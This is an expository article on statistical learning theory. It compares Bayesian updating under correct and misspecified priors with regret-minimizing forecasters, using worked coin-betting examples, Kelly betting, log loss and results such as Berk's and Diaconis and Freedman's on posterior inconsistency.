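# Bayesian updating with a wrong prior, regret-based learning, and methods that combine the two

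## Forecasting as betting: Bayesian updating and regret

Bayesian updating and regret minimization are two ways of learning to forecast from a sequence of outcomes. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of models, each a candidate probability distribution for the outcomes, and gives each model a weight. It then shifts weight toward the models that predicted well. A regret minimizer works without such a list. It adjusts its forecasts in response to its own gains and losses, and aims to do not much worse than some fixed alternative would have. Economists have mostly studied the first approach and computer scientists the second. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) describes the two literatures on asset markets as almost entirely disjoint. The practical question is whether a learner should rely on a list of models or only on its record of gains and losses.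 It can learn very fast with a good list, but with a bad one it can lose a fixed amount every round for a long time.

### A bettor and a coin

Betting lets us compare both kinds of learner by the same measure. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3, independently on each toss. The learner does not know this true distribution, written q. Before each toss, a bettor divides all their wealth between heads and tails, and a bookmaker pays posted odds on the side that comes up.

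Each round then multiplies the bettor's wealth by a ratio, which *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) writes as the share placed on the winning outcome divided by the probability that the odds imply for it. If the bookmaker returns two dollars for every dollar on the winning side, the implied probability is one half. A bettor who splits 70/30 multiplies their wealth by 1.4 after heads and by 0.6 after tails. (All the coin figures are calculations made here.)

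Putting everything on heads makes expected wealth grow by a factor of 1.4 per toss, against 1.16 for the 70/30 split. But the first tails ruins that bettor, and the chance of twenty tosses without one is below one in a thousand. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth instead. When a gambler reinvests, the results of successive rounds multiply, so their logarithms add up and the law of large numbers applies to the sum. This reasoning doesn't depend on how much the gambler enjoys money, but it does require gains to compound. Kelly gave the example of a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week without reinvesting his winnings, who should instead put the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected payoff.

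### One update by hand

Suppose the list holds K models, p_1 to p_K, and write p_k(x) for the probability of outcome x under model k. The prior weights w(1) to w(K) are positive and sum to one. The learner's forecast of the next outcome is the predictive distribution, which is the weighted average of the models:

m(x) = w(1) p_1(x) + … + w(K) p_K(x)

When outcome x occurs, Bayes' rule replaces each weight w(k) by the posterior weight

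w(k) p_k(x) / m(x)

A model therefore gains weight exactly when its probability for the outcome was above the average. The posterior weights become the prior weights for the next toss.

This example uses three models from some of Easley and colleagues' simulations, with heads probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and equal starting weights. The first forecast for heads is 0.7. If the coin lands heads, the weights become 8/21, 7/21 and 6/21, or about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, and the next forecast is 0.710. The middle model's weight stays at one third because its probability for heads equalled the forecast. If the next flip lands tails, the weights become 0.26, 0.34 and 0.39 and the forecast drops to 0.687.

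The same arithmetic describes a betting market. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) replace each model with a bettor and let all the bettors trade at the price that balances the bets for and against. That price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. In the coin example, three bettors each own a third of the money, and the price of heads is 0.7.

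- The bettor who believes 0.8 follows Kelly's rule and stakes a third of their wealth on heads. At that price the win is 1/21 of all the money.
- The bettor who believes 0.6 stakes a seventh of their wealth on tails, which is also 1/21 of all the money, and loses it.
- The bettor who believes 0.7 sees nothing to gain at a price of 0.7 and stays out.

Their shares afterwards are 8/21, 6/21 and 7/21, which equal the posterior weights of the corresponding models. Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 such bettors with random beliefs and equal starting wealth. After 15 rounds, in which the event occurred ten times, the distribution of wealth across beliefs almost perfectly matched the posterior of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. The bettors never changed their beliefs, so the market learned only because money moved from less accurate bettors to more accurate ones.

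In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Beuoy (2026) treats rival forecasting models, such as those that update a team's chance of winning during a game, as Kelly bettors. He uses each model's bankroll as a measure of its credibility before the final result is known.

### Log loss, relative entropy and two ways of being wrong

The log loss of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what happened, measured in nats. A forecast of 0.7 for heads has a loss of 0.357 nats if heads comes up and 1.204 nats if tails does. For the coin with true distribution q, the forecast's average loss is 0.611 nats per toss.

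A learner who forecasts 0.8 instead pays 0.639 nats per toss on average, which is 0.028 more. This expected extra loss per round is the relative entropy of the forecast p when q is true, also called the KL divergence:

D(q, p) = q(heads) ln [q(heads)/p(heads)] + q(tails) ln [q(tails)/p(tails)]

The expected extra log loss is never negative, and is zero only when p equals q. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.6 adds 0.022 nats to the expected loss and a forecast of 0.9 adds 0.154. The penalty rises steeply as a forecast approaches certainty.

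A bettor who knows q should therefore split 70/30 and, as Kelly put it, ignore "the posted odds in placing his bets", as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. The odds still affect how much the bettor earns. *Adaptive strategy in Kelly's horse races model* (2022) gives the long-run growth of log wealth as the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the odds, minus that between the true probabilities and the bets. For this coin at two-for-one odds, the first term is 0.082 nats. The second is zero for the 70/30 bettor, who therefore gains 0.082 nats per toss, while an 80/20 bettor gains 0.054. A 90/10 bettor loses 0.071 per toss, even though the coin favours heads, because their bets are further from the true probabilities than the bookmaker's odds are.

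A prior is misspecified when it gives the true distribution no weight. Easley and colleagues also simulate this case, using models with heads probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for a coin whose true probability is still 0.7. The closest model, 0.8, loses 0.028 nats more per toss than the true model would. A mixture, meaning a fixed weighted average of models, can do better than any one of them. For example, putting 80% weight on the 0.8 model and 20% on the 0.3 model gives a forecast of exactly 0.7. The existence of such a mixture does not guarantee that a learner can find and keep it.

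Distribution shift is a separate problem in which q itself changes, for example when someone swaps the coin after a thousand tosses for one that lands heads with probability 0.3. Even if both coins are on the learner's list, so the prior is never misspecified, the weights will still reflect the old coin when the new one arrives.

### Regret and its three comparators

The regret of a learner after T rounds is its total log loss minus the total log loss of a stated comparator. A method is no-regret if its regret per round goes to zero on every sequence of outcomes. Total regret may still grow without limit, provided it grows more slowly than T. For example, a learner with a regret of 100 nats after 10,000 rounds has lost an average of 0.01 nats per round more than the comparator.

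Regret guarantees are meant to hold for every sequence of data. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) includes worst-case assumptions in its definition of the field, so the data need not be random, and an opponent may even choose them. In a foreword to the book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi points out that this leaves more freedom in choosing what to compare the learner with, including comparators that use different models at different times. A statement about regret therefore means little without a named comparator, and three comparators recur in the dispute between Bayesian and no-regret learning.

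If a fixed distribution q generates the outcomes, q is the natural benchmark. Regret against q measures how much worse the forecaster does because they didn't know q at the start.

The best single model is the one on a given list with the lowest total loss on the outcomes that occurred. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) measures regret this way, against the best predictor in a class fixed in advance. The comparison makes sense even if no true distribution exists, but if the list is poor, its best model is easy to match.

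The best fixed forecast in hindsight is the single probability that would have done best on the actual sequence. For a coin, it equals the observed share of heads. Easley and colleagues measure regret against this forecast, and they note that no one could follow it in practice because it depends on future tosses. Even a bettor who knows q has regret against it. For a long sequence with S possible outcomes, they put the expected regret at about (S − 1)/2 nats, which does not grow with further tosses. For a coin, this is half a nat.

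The three can disagree about the same learner on the same data. Suppose 78 of 100 tosses land heads, a run at least that lucky being roughly a one-in-twenty event for this coin. The Bayesian with models 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and equal prior weights then has a total log loss of 53.71 nats. (Multiplying its successive forecasts together gives the weighted average of the probabilities of the whole sequence under the three models, which makes the total easy to compute.)

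| Comparator | Its forecast for heads | Its total log loss | The Bayesian's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.70 | 54.31 | −0.60 |
| Best single model | 0.80 | 52.81 | 0.90 |
| Best fixed forecast in hindsight | 0.78 | 52.69 | 1.02 |

The Bayesian's regret against the true distribution is negative, meaning that the learner did better than a forecaster who knew the coin's true bias. This occurred because the sequence happened to suit the 0.8 model and the weights shifted toward it. The hindsight comparator is the best of all fixed forecasts, so it is always at least as hard to beat as either of the other comparators when those are fixed forecasts.

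The other two can rank in either order. If the list includes the truth, the best single model does at least as well as the truth by definition. With the misspecified list of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the best single model falls behind the truth by about 0.028 nats per toss in the long run. A Bayesian with that list can therefore have a small regret against its own best model while its regret against the true distribution grows in proportion to T. People who agree on all of these numbers may still disagree about whether the learner succeeded.

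Regret in the sense used here accumulates over many rounds, and the learner revises its forecast after each. It is not the feeling of regret, which some theories say people choose so as to avoid. It is related to the minimax regret of decision theory, but that rule settles a single decision before the facts are in. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defined the "loss" of an act as its shortfall from the best act available in the same circumstances, and proposed choosing the act whose largest loss is smallest. His example is a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it lowers utility by 1 unit. Using it raises utility by 1 unit if it is sound and lowers it by 10 if it is not. A person who judges each act by its worst outcome, rather than its largest loss, replaces the ladder however strongly tests suggest it is sound, which Savage thought absurd. Under Savage's rule, replacing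 a sound ladder has a shortfall of 2 units and using a defective one a shortfall of 9, so a reliable test has value because it helps to avoid both.

### Why the posted odds cancel

The link between money and regret takes three lines of algebra. Let bettors A and B face the same odds, and let each divide all their wealth according to their current forecast. Write a_t and b_t for the probabilities they gave to the outcome that occurred in round t, and o_t for the payout per dollar on that outcome. After T rounds A's wealth is the starting wealth times the product of all the factors a_t o_t, and B's is the starting wealth times the product of all the factors b_t o_t. Dividing one by the other removes every o_t. Taking logarithms leaves

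ln (A's wealth / B's wealth) = B's total log loss − A's total log loss + c

where c is the logarithm of the ratio of their starting wealths. Subtracting the loss of any one comparator from both totals changes nothing, so

ln (A's wealth / B's wealth) = B's regret − A's regret + c

Suppose ten coin tosses give seven heads. A and B each start with a dollar and bet all their money on every toss, with A splitting it 70/30 between heads and tails and B splitting it 80/20. At two-for-one odds, A ends with $2.28 and B with $1.72. If the bookmaker instead pays 1.25 for one on heads and 5 for one on tails, A ends with $1.33 and B with $1.00. A ends with 1.33 times as much as B in both cases because the odds cancel in the ratio. The natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.28, is the difference in their total log loss.

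The identity holds for every sequence and every T. *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* (2021) uses the special case where the rival is a bettor who never changes how they split their wealth. The learner's regret is then the logarithm of the ratio of the rival's wealth to the learner's. Easley and colleagues use the general form to determine which learners survive in a market, meaning their share of total wealth does not shrink to zero.

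The algebra requires both bettors to stake all their money and never to put zero on an outcome that occurs. Kelly showed that if the bookmaker keeps a cut, a bettor may do better to hold some money back, and how much depends on the odds. The way the bettor splits the money then no longer directly shows their forecast.

In the table, a regret of −0.60 means that the Bayesian finished about 1.8 times as rich as a bettor who knew the coin and started with the same amount of money. A regret of 1.02 means that a bettor who happened to use 0.78 from the first toss would have finished about 2.8 times as rich as the Bayesian. The choice of comparator doesn't affect the difference in regret between two learners, because it enters both regrets equally. It does matter when someone claims that a method has low regret without comparing it to another method.

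## How much a small prior weight costs

A Bayesian learner can start out almost certain of a wrong model and still do well, as long as the right model has some prior weight. Under log loss, a learner who gives a model the prior weight w loses at most ln(1/w) nats more than someone who forecasts with that model from the first round. For a weight of one in a million this is 13.8 nats, however long the sequence lasts. (The coin figures are again calculations made here.)

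### One account per model

Suppose a bettor divides their money into K accounts at the start, one for each model, in proportion to the prior weights. They bet each account's whole balance according to its model and never move money between accounts. Their combined bets on heads and tails follow the average of the models, weighted by the account balances. As in the market with three bettors, each account's share of the total equals its model's posterior weight, so this bettor makes the same bets as the Bayesian learner. The Bayesian's wealth is therefore the sum of the account balances, which is never less than any one of them.

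The same argument works with probabilities. The learner gives the first outcome the probability m(x_1), and gives the second the sum of all the terms w(k) p_k(x_1) p_k(x_2), divided by m(x_1). Multiplying the two forecasts cancels m(x_1), and a similar cancellation happens in every later round. The product of all the forecasts is

m(x_1, …, x_T) = w(1) p_1(x_1, …, x_T) + … + w(K) p_K(x_1, …, x_T)

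No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

Bayesian's total log loss ≤ model k's total log loss + ln(1/w(k))

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) proves the bound this way, and Easley and colleagues prove it in terms of wealth. Neither proof assumes that the outcomes are random or that model k is true, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

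Bayes' rule gives model k a posterior weight of w(k) p_k(x_1, …, x_T) / m(x_1, …, x_T) after the whole sequence. The learner's extra loss against model k is therefore exactly the logarithm of the ratio of the model's posterior weight to its prior weight. In the earlier example with 78 heads in 100 tosses, the weight of the 0.8 model rose from 1/3 to 0.82, so the regret is ln(0.82 × 3) = 0.90, which matches the table.

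A small prior weight adds to the learner's regret only once because the learner keeps updating. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) also considers a forecaster who averages the models with the same weights in every round. The bound on that forecaster's regret relative to the best fixed weights in hindsight grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### A one-in-a-million model

Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and the learner assigns a weight of one in a million to that model and the rest to a fair coin. Each head raises the log odds of the 0.7 model by 0.336 and each tail lowers them by 0.511. On average they rise by 0.0823 per toss, which is the relative entropy of the fair-coin forecast. The log odds start at −13.8, so they reach zero after about 168 tosses on average, with a standard deviation of about 60 tosses.

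| Prior weight on the 0.7 model | Maximum extra loss (nats) | Average tosses until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 84 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 168 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | 27.6 | 336 |

By the time the odds are even, the learner has already lost 13.1 of the 13.8 nats. A wrong model closer to the truth takes longer to rule out but adds less loss per toss. If the rest of the weight were on 0.6 instead of 0.5, the odds would take about 640 tosses to become even, and the maximum loss would still be 13.8 nats.

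Whether a loss of 13.8 nats is large depends on the comparison. Suppose three bettors each start with a dollar, the bookmaker pays two for one, and 210 of the first 300 tosses land heads. The bettor who knew the coin's bias would have about $52.5 billion. The Bayesian would have about $52,500, a millionth as much, and the bettor certain that the coin is fair would still have one dollar. The Bayesian never makes up the factor of a million, but the gap stops growing, and after 10,000 tosses it averages 0.0014 nats per toss. The bettor certain that the coin is fair keeps falling further behind, by 0.0823 nats per toss on average.

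A long run of contrary data can also make a weight this small, and the learner then incurs losses while building it up again. The calculation assumes that the learner sees every outcome regardless of what they bet. Small weights lead to larger losses when the learner's actions limit what they see.

### Regret against the best forecast in hindsight

So far we have measured regret against a model on the list. Easley and colleagues prove the result given earlier, that even a bettor who knows q has an expected regret of about (S − 1)/2 nats against the best fixed forecast in hindsight.

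Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and q forecasts that probability. If the share of heads in T tosses is h, the best fixed forecast in hindsight is h, and it beats q by T times the relative entropy of h with respect to q. For h near 0.7, that relative entropy is about (h − 0.7)² / 0.42. Since (h − 0.7)² averages 0.21/T, q's expected regret is about half a nat for any large T. A longer sequence gives the hindsight forecast more rounds to gain on q, but it also brings h closer to 0.7, and the two effects cancel. For a six-sided die, the expected regret is about 2.5 nats.

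A Bayesian whose finite list of models includes q adds at most ln(1/w) to this, where w is q's prior weight. Easley and colleagues conclude that this learner's expected regret stays below a constant at all times. For a coin, the constant is about 0.5 + ln 3 ≈ 1.6 nats if the list has three equally weighted models, and about 14.3 nats if the true model's weight is one in a million.

It follows that the Bayesian survives in a market even against a bettor who knows q, though possibly with very little wealth. If the two start with equal wealth, the learner with the one-in-a-million weight ends up with about a millionth of the total.

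Smaller differences in the prior affect wealth for just as long. Easley and colleagues simulated two Bayesians who start with equal wealth and each weight their own models equally. The first has the models 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second has those three plus 0.5. The true model therefore starts with a weight of 1/3 for the first and 1/4 for the second. Once both learn the truth, their forecasts agree and money stops moving between them. The first should end with about 4/7 of the money.

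### A prior over every possible bias

A learner without a short list of candidate biases can spread the prior over all possible biases. With a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1, the forecast probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Each exact bias has zero weight, so the bound ln(1/w) is infinite. The learner still does well because the biases close to 0.7 give forecasts almost as good as those from 0.7 itself, and together they have positive weight.

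*Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) explains how the prior weight near the truth determines the extra loss. After T rounds, the data can usually be used to estimate a single parameter to within about 1/√T. Models within that distance of the truth fit the data about equally well, and their combined prior weight is roughly proportional to 1/√T. The extra loss is the logarithm of one over that weight, or (1/2) ln T plus a constant. With d parameters, these models fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of about 1/√T, and the extra loss becomes (d/2) ln T plus a constant. *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* (Clarke and Barron, 1990) derives this rate for the expected extra loss relative to the true distribution.

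For the 0.7 coin and a uniform prior, the expected extra loss is about 1.7 nats after 100 tosses, 4.0 after 10,000 and 6.3 after a million. This loss grows without limit, so the learner eventually falls behind any competitor whose finite list of models includes the truth. Easley and colleagues point out that the learner does not survive against such a competitor. But this can take a very long time, since the extra loss from the uniform prior takes more than three trillion tosses to match the loss from putting a one-in-a-million weight on the right model.

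The shape of the prior changes only the constant. For a coin, Jeffreys' prior puts more weight on biases near 0 and 1, which makes the constant the same for every bias. After 10,000 tosses, it adds about 4.3 nats of log loss unless the bias is extremely close to 0 or 1, while the uniform prior adds 4.0 nats at a bias of 0.7 and 5.5 at 0.99. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, show that variants of Jeffreys' prior asymptotically achieve the smallest possible worst-case regret against the best fit in hindsight for a broad class of model families.

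The number of parameters matters much more. Lattimore and Hutter apply their result to a process with N states in which the chance of each next state depends on the current one. This takes N(N − 1) parameters. With ten states, that is 90 parameters, and the extra loss grows as 45 ln T, compared with 0.5 ln T for the coin.

### When the truth is in the support and the learner still misses it

With infinitely many parameters, a Bayesian is not even guaranteed to learn the truth eventually. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) ask when a Bayesian's posterior will concentrate around the true distribution. For a coin, this happens exactly when the prior gives positive weight to every open interval around the true bias, meaning that the true bias lies in the prior's support. Having the truth in the prior's support is also enough for any smooth family with finitely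 many parameters.

If a die has infinitely many faces, positive prior weight near the true distribution does not guarantee that the posterior converges to it. In 1963, Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of a certain geometric distribution. When that distribution generates the data, the posterior increasingly concentrates on a different geometric distribution.

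This is consistent with the bound, which requires prior weight on models close to the truth in log loss. If models with a combined prior weight of w each lose at most ε nats per round more than q on average, the learner's expected extra loss after T rounds is at most ln(1/w) + εT. For a coin, any bias close enough to the true one meets this condition. With infinitely many possible outcomes, a model can match q's probabilities for a thousand of them and assign zero to another, so its log loss becomes infinite the first time that outcome occurs. A neighbourhood in Freedman's sense can include such models.

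Some Bayesians replied that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's. Diaconis and Freedman answered with a more ordinary problem, estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors have an unknown symmetric distribution. The statistician uses a normal prior for the quantity and a Dirichlet prior centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution for the errors. Dirichlet priors are a common choice for unknown distributions. If no two measurements coincide, the estimate can behave as if the errors were Cauchy.

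Suppose the true value is 0 and the errors cluster around +2 and −2. A Cauchy distribution allows for extreme errors, so it fits these data best when centred near one cluster, with the other treated as outliers. If all the errors were exactly +2 or −2, the best-fitting centres would be at about +1.73 and −1.73. Diaconis and Freedman prove that for some smooth error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate keeps moving between two wrong values like these, however much data arrives. The mean or median would give the right answer.

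The failure also shows up in log loss. In a discussion published with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, Andrew Barron argued that the Dirichlet is a poor prior because it assigns the data exponentially lower probability than any fixed distribution for independent draws does. A learner who bets with this prior falls behind every such distribution at a steady rate.

A 1948 theorem of Doob's implies that a Bayesian can be certain, by their own prior, of converging to the truth. The exceptions have a prior probability of zero, and Diaconis and Freedman accept that someone who really holds a sharply defined prior can ignore them. But most statisticians have only rough prior opinions and choose the exact prior for mathematical convenience. In a problem with many parameters, the arbitrary details of that prior can outweigh any amount of data.

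They prove their theorems for infinitely long sequences and don't measure the effect on finite samples, though they expect similar trouble in large problems. A small change to the prior may be enough to fix the problem. For the infinite die, they describe priors that can approximate any other prior as closely as one likes and whose posteriors converge to the truth, whatever it is. They also suggest testing a prior on imaginary data and revising it if the posterior looks unreasonable.

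### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended never assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone does not settle. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Bayes' rule updates weights by multiplying them, so a weight of zero stays zero whatever the data, but a weight of one in a million can recover within a few hundred tosses.

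No finite list of models can fully satisfy the rule. A coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, and a list of K models gives all but K of those numbers no weight. A longer list narrows the gaps but can't close them. A learner with 101 equally weighted models, spaced 0.01 apart, loses at most 4.6 nats because of the small weights. If the true bias is 0.705, even the best model on the list also loses about 0.00006 nats per toss, which adds up to 0.6 nats after 10,000 tosses and 60 after a million.

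A continuous prior fills these gaps, but only within the family it covers. The uniform prior over biases assumes independent tosses, so it gives no weight to a coin whose chance of heads depends on the previous toss. The learner can include such coins by adding a second parameter, but would still leave out coins whose chance of heads depends on the previous two tosses.

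## What happens when the true model has no prior weight

If the true distribution is missing from a Bayesian learner's list, the learner usually becomes certain of the nearest wrong model and then loses a fixed amount every round. The bound of ln(1/w) still holds, but it only compares the learner with models on the list. (The coin figures and other small worked examples are again calculations made here.)

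### How the posterior settles on a wrong model

Take any two models, j and k. After an outcome x, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of k against j by p_k(x)/p_j(x), so the log odds change by ln p_k(x) − ln p_j(x). If q generates the outcomes independently, the average change per round is

D(q, p_j) − D(q, p_k)

By the law of large numbers, the log odds after t rounds are close to t times this difference. The prior odds only add a constant, which soon stops mattering. If one model has a smaller relative entropy than all the others, its log odds against each of them keep rising and its weight goes to one, whether or not it is true.

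The result goes back to Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). For the 0.7 coin and the models 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the relative entropies are 0.1537, 0.0282 and 0.3389. The log odds of the 0.8 model therefore rise by an average of 0.126 per toss against the 0.9 model and by 0.311 against the 0.3 model. The table starts from equal weights and assumes that exactly 70% of the tosses land heads.

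| Tosses so far | Weight on 0.9 | Weight on 0.8 | Weight on 0.3 | Forecast for heads | Expected extra loss on the next toss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.214 | 0.752 | 0.034 | 0.805 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.028 |

The learner's first forecast is much better than the one it settles on. The equal weights happened to give a mixture close to the truth, and updating on the data then moved the weights away from that mixture. An 80/20 mixture of the 0.8 and 0.3 models would match the truth exactly.

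The learner can't keep that mixture because it updates like the bettor with one account per model, who never moves money between accounts. The 0.3 account therefore shrinks to nothing relative to the 0.8 account. To keep their combined bets at 70/30, the bettor would have to restore an 80/20 split between the accounts before each toss. A posterior weight reflects how well a model predicted the whole sequence by itself, and the 0.3 model predicted it badly, even though a small amount of that model would improve the forecast. Some partial updates do learn the best mixture.

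The loss of 0.0282 nats per toss adds up to 13.8 nats after about 490 tosses and 282 nats after 10,000. If the truth had a prior weight of just one in a million, the total loss could never exceed 13.8 nats.

Berk also showed that the posterior does not, in general, settle on a single model. It concentrates on a set that may contain several, and it may never converge within that set. Suppose a coin is fair and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.4. They are equally far from the truth, so each toss moves the log odds between them up or down by 0.405 with equal probability, and the log odds never converge. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 91% chance that the learner is more than 99% sure of one model, but given enough time it will become just as sure of the other. On most tosses, its expected loss is about 0.02 nats higher than that of an even mixture of the two models,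 which would predict the true probability of 0.5.

Later work showed when this kind of trouble does not arise. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, and found that exponential models, which include the coin model, are well behaved under mild assumptions. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that the posterior also converges to the nearest models in problems with infinitely many parameters, under further conditions on the prior and the size of the model class.

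### How long a nearly correct prior lasts

Easley and colleagues show that once the learner's forecasts settle on a model p other than the true model q, the average extra loss per round converges to D(q, p), so regret grows in proportion to T. The difference between the misspecified Bayesian's regret and a no-regret learner's therefore goes to infinity, and the Bayesian's share of the market goes to zero. This happens for any positive D(q, p), however small.

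A tiny error may still take a long time to matter. Let ε be the total variation distance between the nearest model and the truth, which for a coin is the difference in their probabilities of heads. By Pinsker's inequality, the relative entropy is at least 2ε², so a Bayesian who has already settled on that model loses at least 2ε²t nats to the true distribution over t rounds. If a rival starts with the same wealth and loses f(t) nats to the true distribution, the Bayesian keeps more than half of their combined wealth until about the time when f(t) = 2ε²t.

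Easley and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian survives for a time of order 1/ε² against a rival with constant regret, 1/ε³ against one with logarithmic regret, and 1/ε⁴ against one whose regret grows as √t. The 1/ε³ figure is a valid but loose upper bound, because solving ln t = 2ε²t gives a time of about (1/ε²) ln(1/ε) when ε is small.

| Error in the nearest model (ε) | Rounds until a rival with a fixed loss of 1 nat catches up | Rival losing ln t nats | Rival losing √t nats |
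|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 280 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 54,500 | 25 million |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 7.9 million | 250 billion |

For ε = 0.001, the bound of 1/ε³ would be a billion rounds instead of 7.9 million. The same equation gives the accuracy a list needs for a given horizon. For example, the nearest model on the list must be within about 0.02 of the truth to last 10,000 rounds against a rival who loses ln t nats.

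Easley and colleagues ran a million-round simulation of the Bayesian with models 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 against a learner using UCB, a no-regret method that tries a list of options and increasingly favours those that have paid best. The Bayesian held half of the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds. In the second half of the run, the UCB learner held almost all the wealth in almost every round. However, the UCB learner's options were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, which included the true distribution, 0.7, that the Bayesian lacked. The simulation therefore illustrates the theorem but does not compare the two methods on equal information.

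### Small errors in every update

A learner can have the true model among its candidates and still fail to converge to it. Easley and colleagues consider a learner that slightly misweighs the evidence. In each round, a coin flip decides whether the learner multiplies the new evidence by 1 + η and the accumulated log odds by 1 − η, or the reverse. Both weights are correct on average.

But multiplying by 1 − η once and by 1 + η once leaves a factor of 1 − η², which is less than one. The influence of old evidence therefore shrinks exponentially, and the log odds keep fluctuating instead of rising without limit. Easley and colleagues conclude that the learner never converges and its regret is linear.

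The theorem gives no rate for this loss, which may be far too small to notice. If η is 0.01, a piece of evidence typically loses half its influence after about 14,000 tosses. In that time, a 0.7 coin produces more than 1,100 nats of evidence against a fair-coin model, so the fair-coin model should have negligible weight almost all the time. Linear regret implies only that the loss eventually exceeds any constant, which could take longer than any practical horizon if updating errors are small.

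### When the nearest model recommends the wrong action

So far the learner's aim has matched log loss. With other aims, the model closest to the truth in relative entropy can be the wrong one to use. *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models* (Massari and Newton, 2020) describes a learner who earns a dollar for each correct guess about the coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. The learner has two models, which put the probability of heads at 0.45 and 0.9. The relative entropies from the truth to these models are 0.127 and 0.154, so Bayes' rule settles on 0.45. The learner then always guesses tails and is right 30% of the time, whereas with the 0.9 model it would always guess heads and be right 70% of the time.

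The difficulty comes from how the learner is paid. A bettor who divides all their wealth according to the model, at two-for-one odds, would lose 0.045 nats per toss with the 0.45 model and 0.071 with the 0.9 model, so Bayes' rule picks the better of two bad models for that bettor. If the learner is instead paid per correct guess, only the side of one half on which the forecast falls matters, and log loss can rank a model on the wrong side above one on the right side. Massari and Newton propose weighting each model by the payoffs of the action it recommends, which leads this learner to guess heads.

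### When more data keeps favouring bad models

With infinitely many models, the posterior may not even concentrate on the one nearest the truth. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford prove this for classifiers, which guess a yes-or-no label from an input. They turn each classifier into a probability model by assuming that it errs at the same rate on every input.

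In their construction, one good classifier errs on, say, 20% of inputs, and infinitely many bad ones err on 35%. The bad ones are all correct on the easy inputs, which make up 30%, and each guesses at random on the hard ones. After 100 inputs, about 70 of them hard, the chance that a particular bad classifier has made no mistakes is one in 2^70. But at least one of the first 2^70 or so will probably have made none.

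The prior weights decrease slowly down the list, so this lucky classifier starts with a weight of roughly one in 2^70, a penalty of 48.5 nats. The good classifier has made about 20 errors, for a log loss of about 50.0 nats. Ignoring smaller terms, the lucky classifier therefore has more posterior weight. It will soon start making mistakes, but by then another classifier further down the list will have made none.

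The Bayesian's error rate therefore stays near 35%, no matter how much data arrives. The largest gap the construction allows is about 16 percentage points, with an error rate of 20% for the best classifier and 36% for the Bayesian. Grünwald and Langford also prove an upper bound on the Bayesian's long-run average error rate. If the best classifier errs 1% of the time, for example, the bound is about 8%.

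The result holds even if the good classifier starts with 99% of the prior weight. It therefore differs from the failures that Diaconis and Freedman found, where the truth had a prior weight of zero. If the good classifier's probability model were exactly true, this prior weight would guarantee that the posterior concentrated on it.

All of this is consistent with the ln(1/w) bound, because the learner does well in log loss. The bad classifiers with perfect records agree on the easy inputs and split about evenly on the hard ones, so their average is confident about the easy inputs and unsure about the hard ones. This describes the data better than any single model can, since each model assumes the same error rate everywhere. But the person using the classifier wants correct labels, and on the hard inputs the average is no better than a guess.

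Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in a much more ordinary setting. The task was to predict a number Y from up to 50 or 100 input variables. Each model used the first k variables, for some k, and assumed normally distributed noise with the same variance for all inputs. Only the first four variables mattered, each with a coefficient of 0.1. When the noise variance really was constant, at 1/40, the Bayesian learner did very well, and equally well with 50 and 100 variables.

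Grünwald and van Ommen then replaced about half of the data points with ones where every input and Y were exactly zero, and doubled the noise variance of the rest. The four-variable model with the correct coefficients was still the nearest and still gave the best predictions in squared error. But on average over 30 runs, Bayesian updating favoured models with too many variables, predicted poorly and overestimated its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 variables than with 50. They take this as a strong sign, though not a proof, that it would never recover with infinitely many variables.

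In a version with a single input and polynomial models, discarding the points at zero, which made up half of the data, improved the Bayesian learner's predictions, even though those points lie exactly on the line it should find. It did very well when trained only on the other points.

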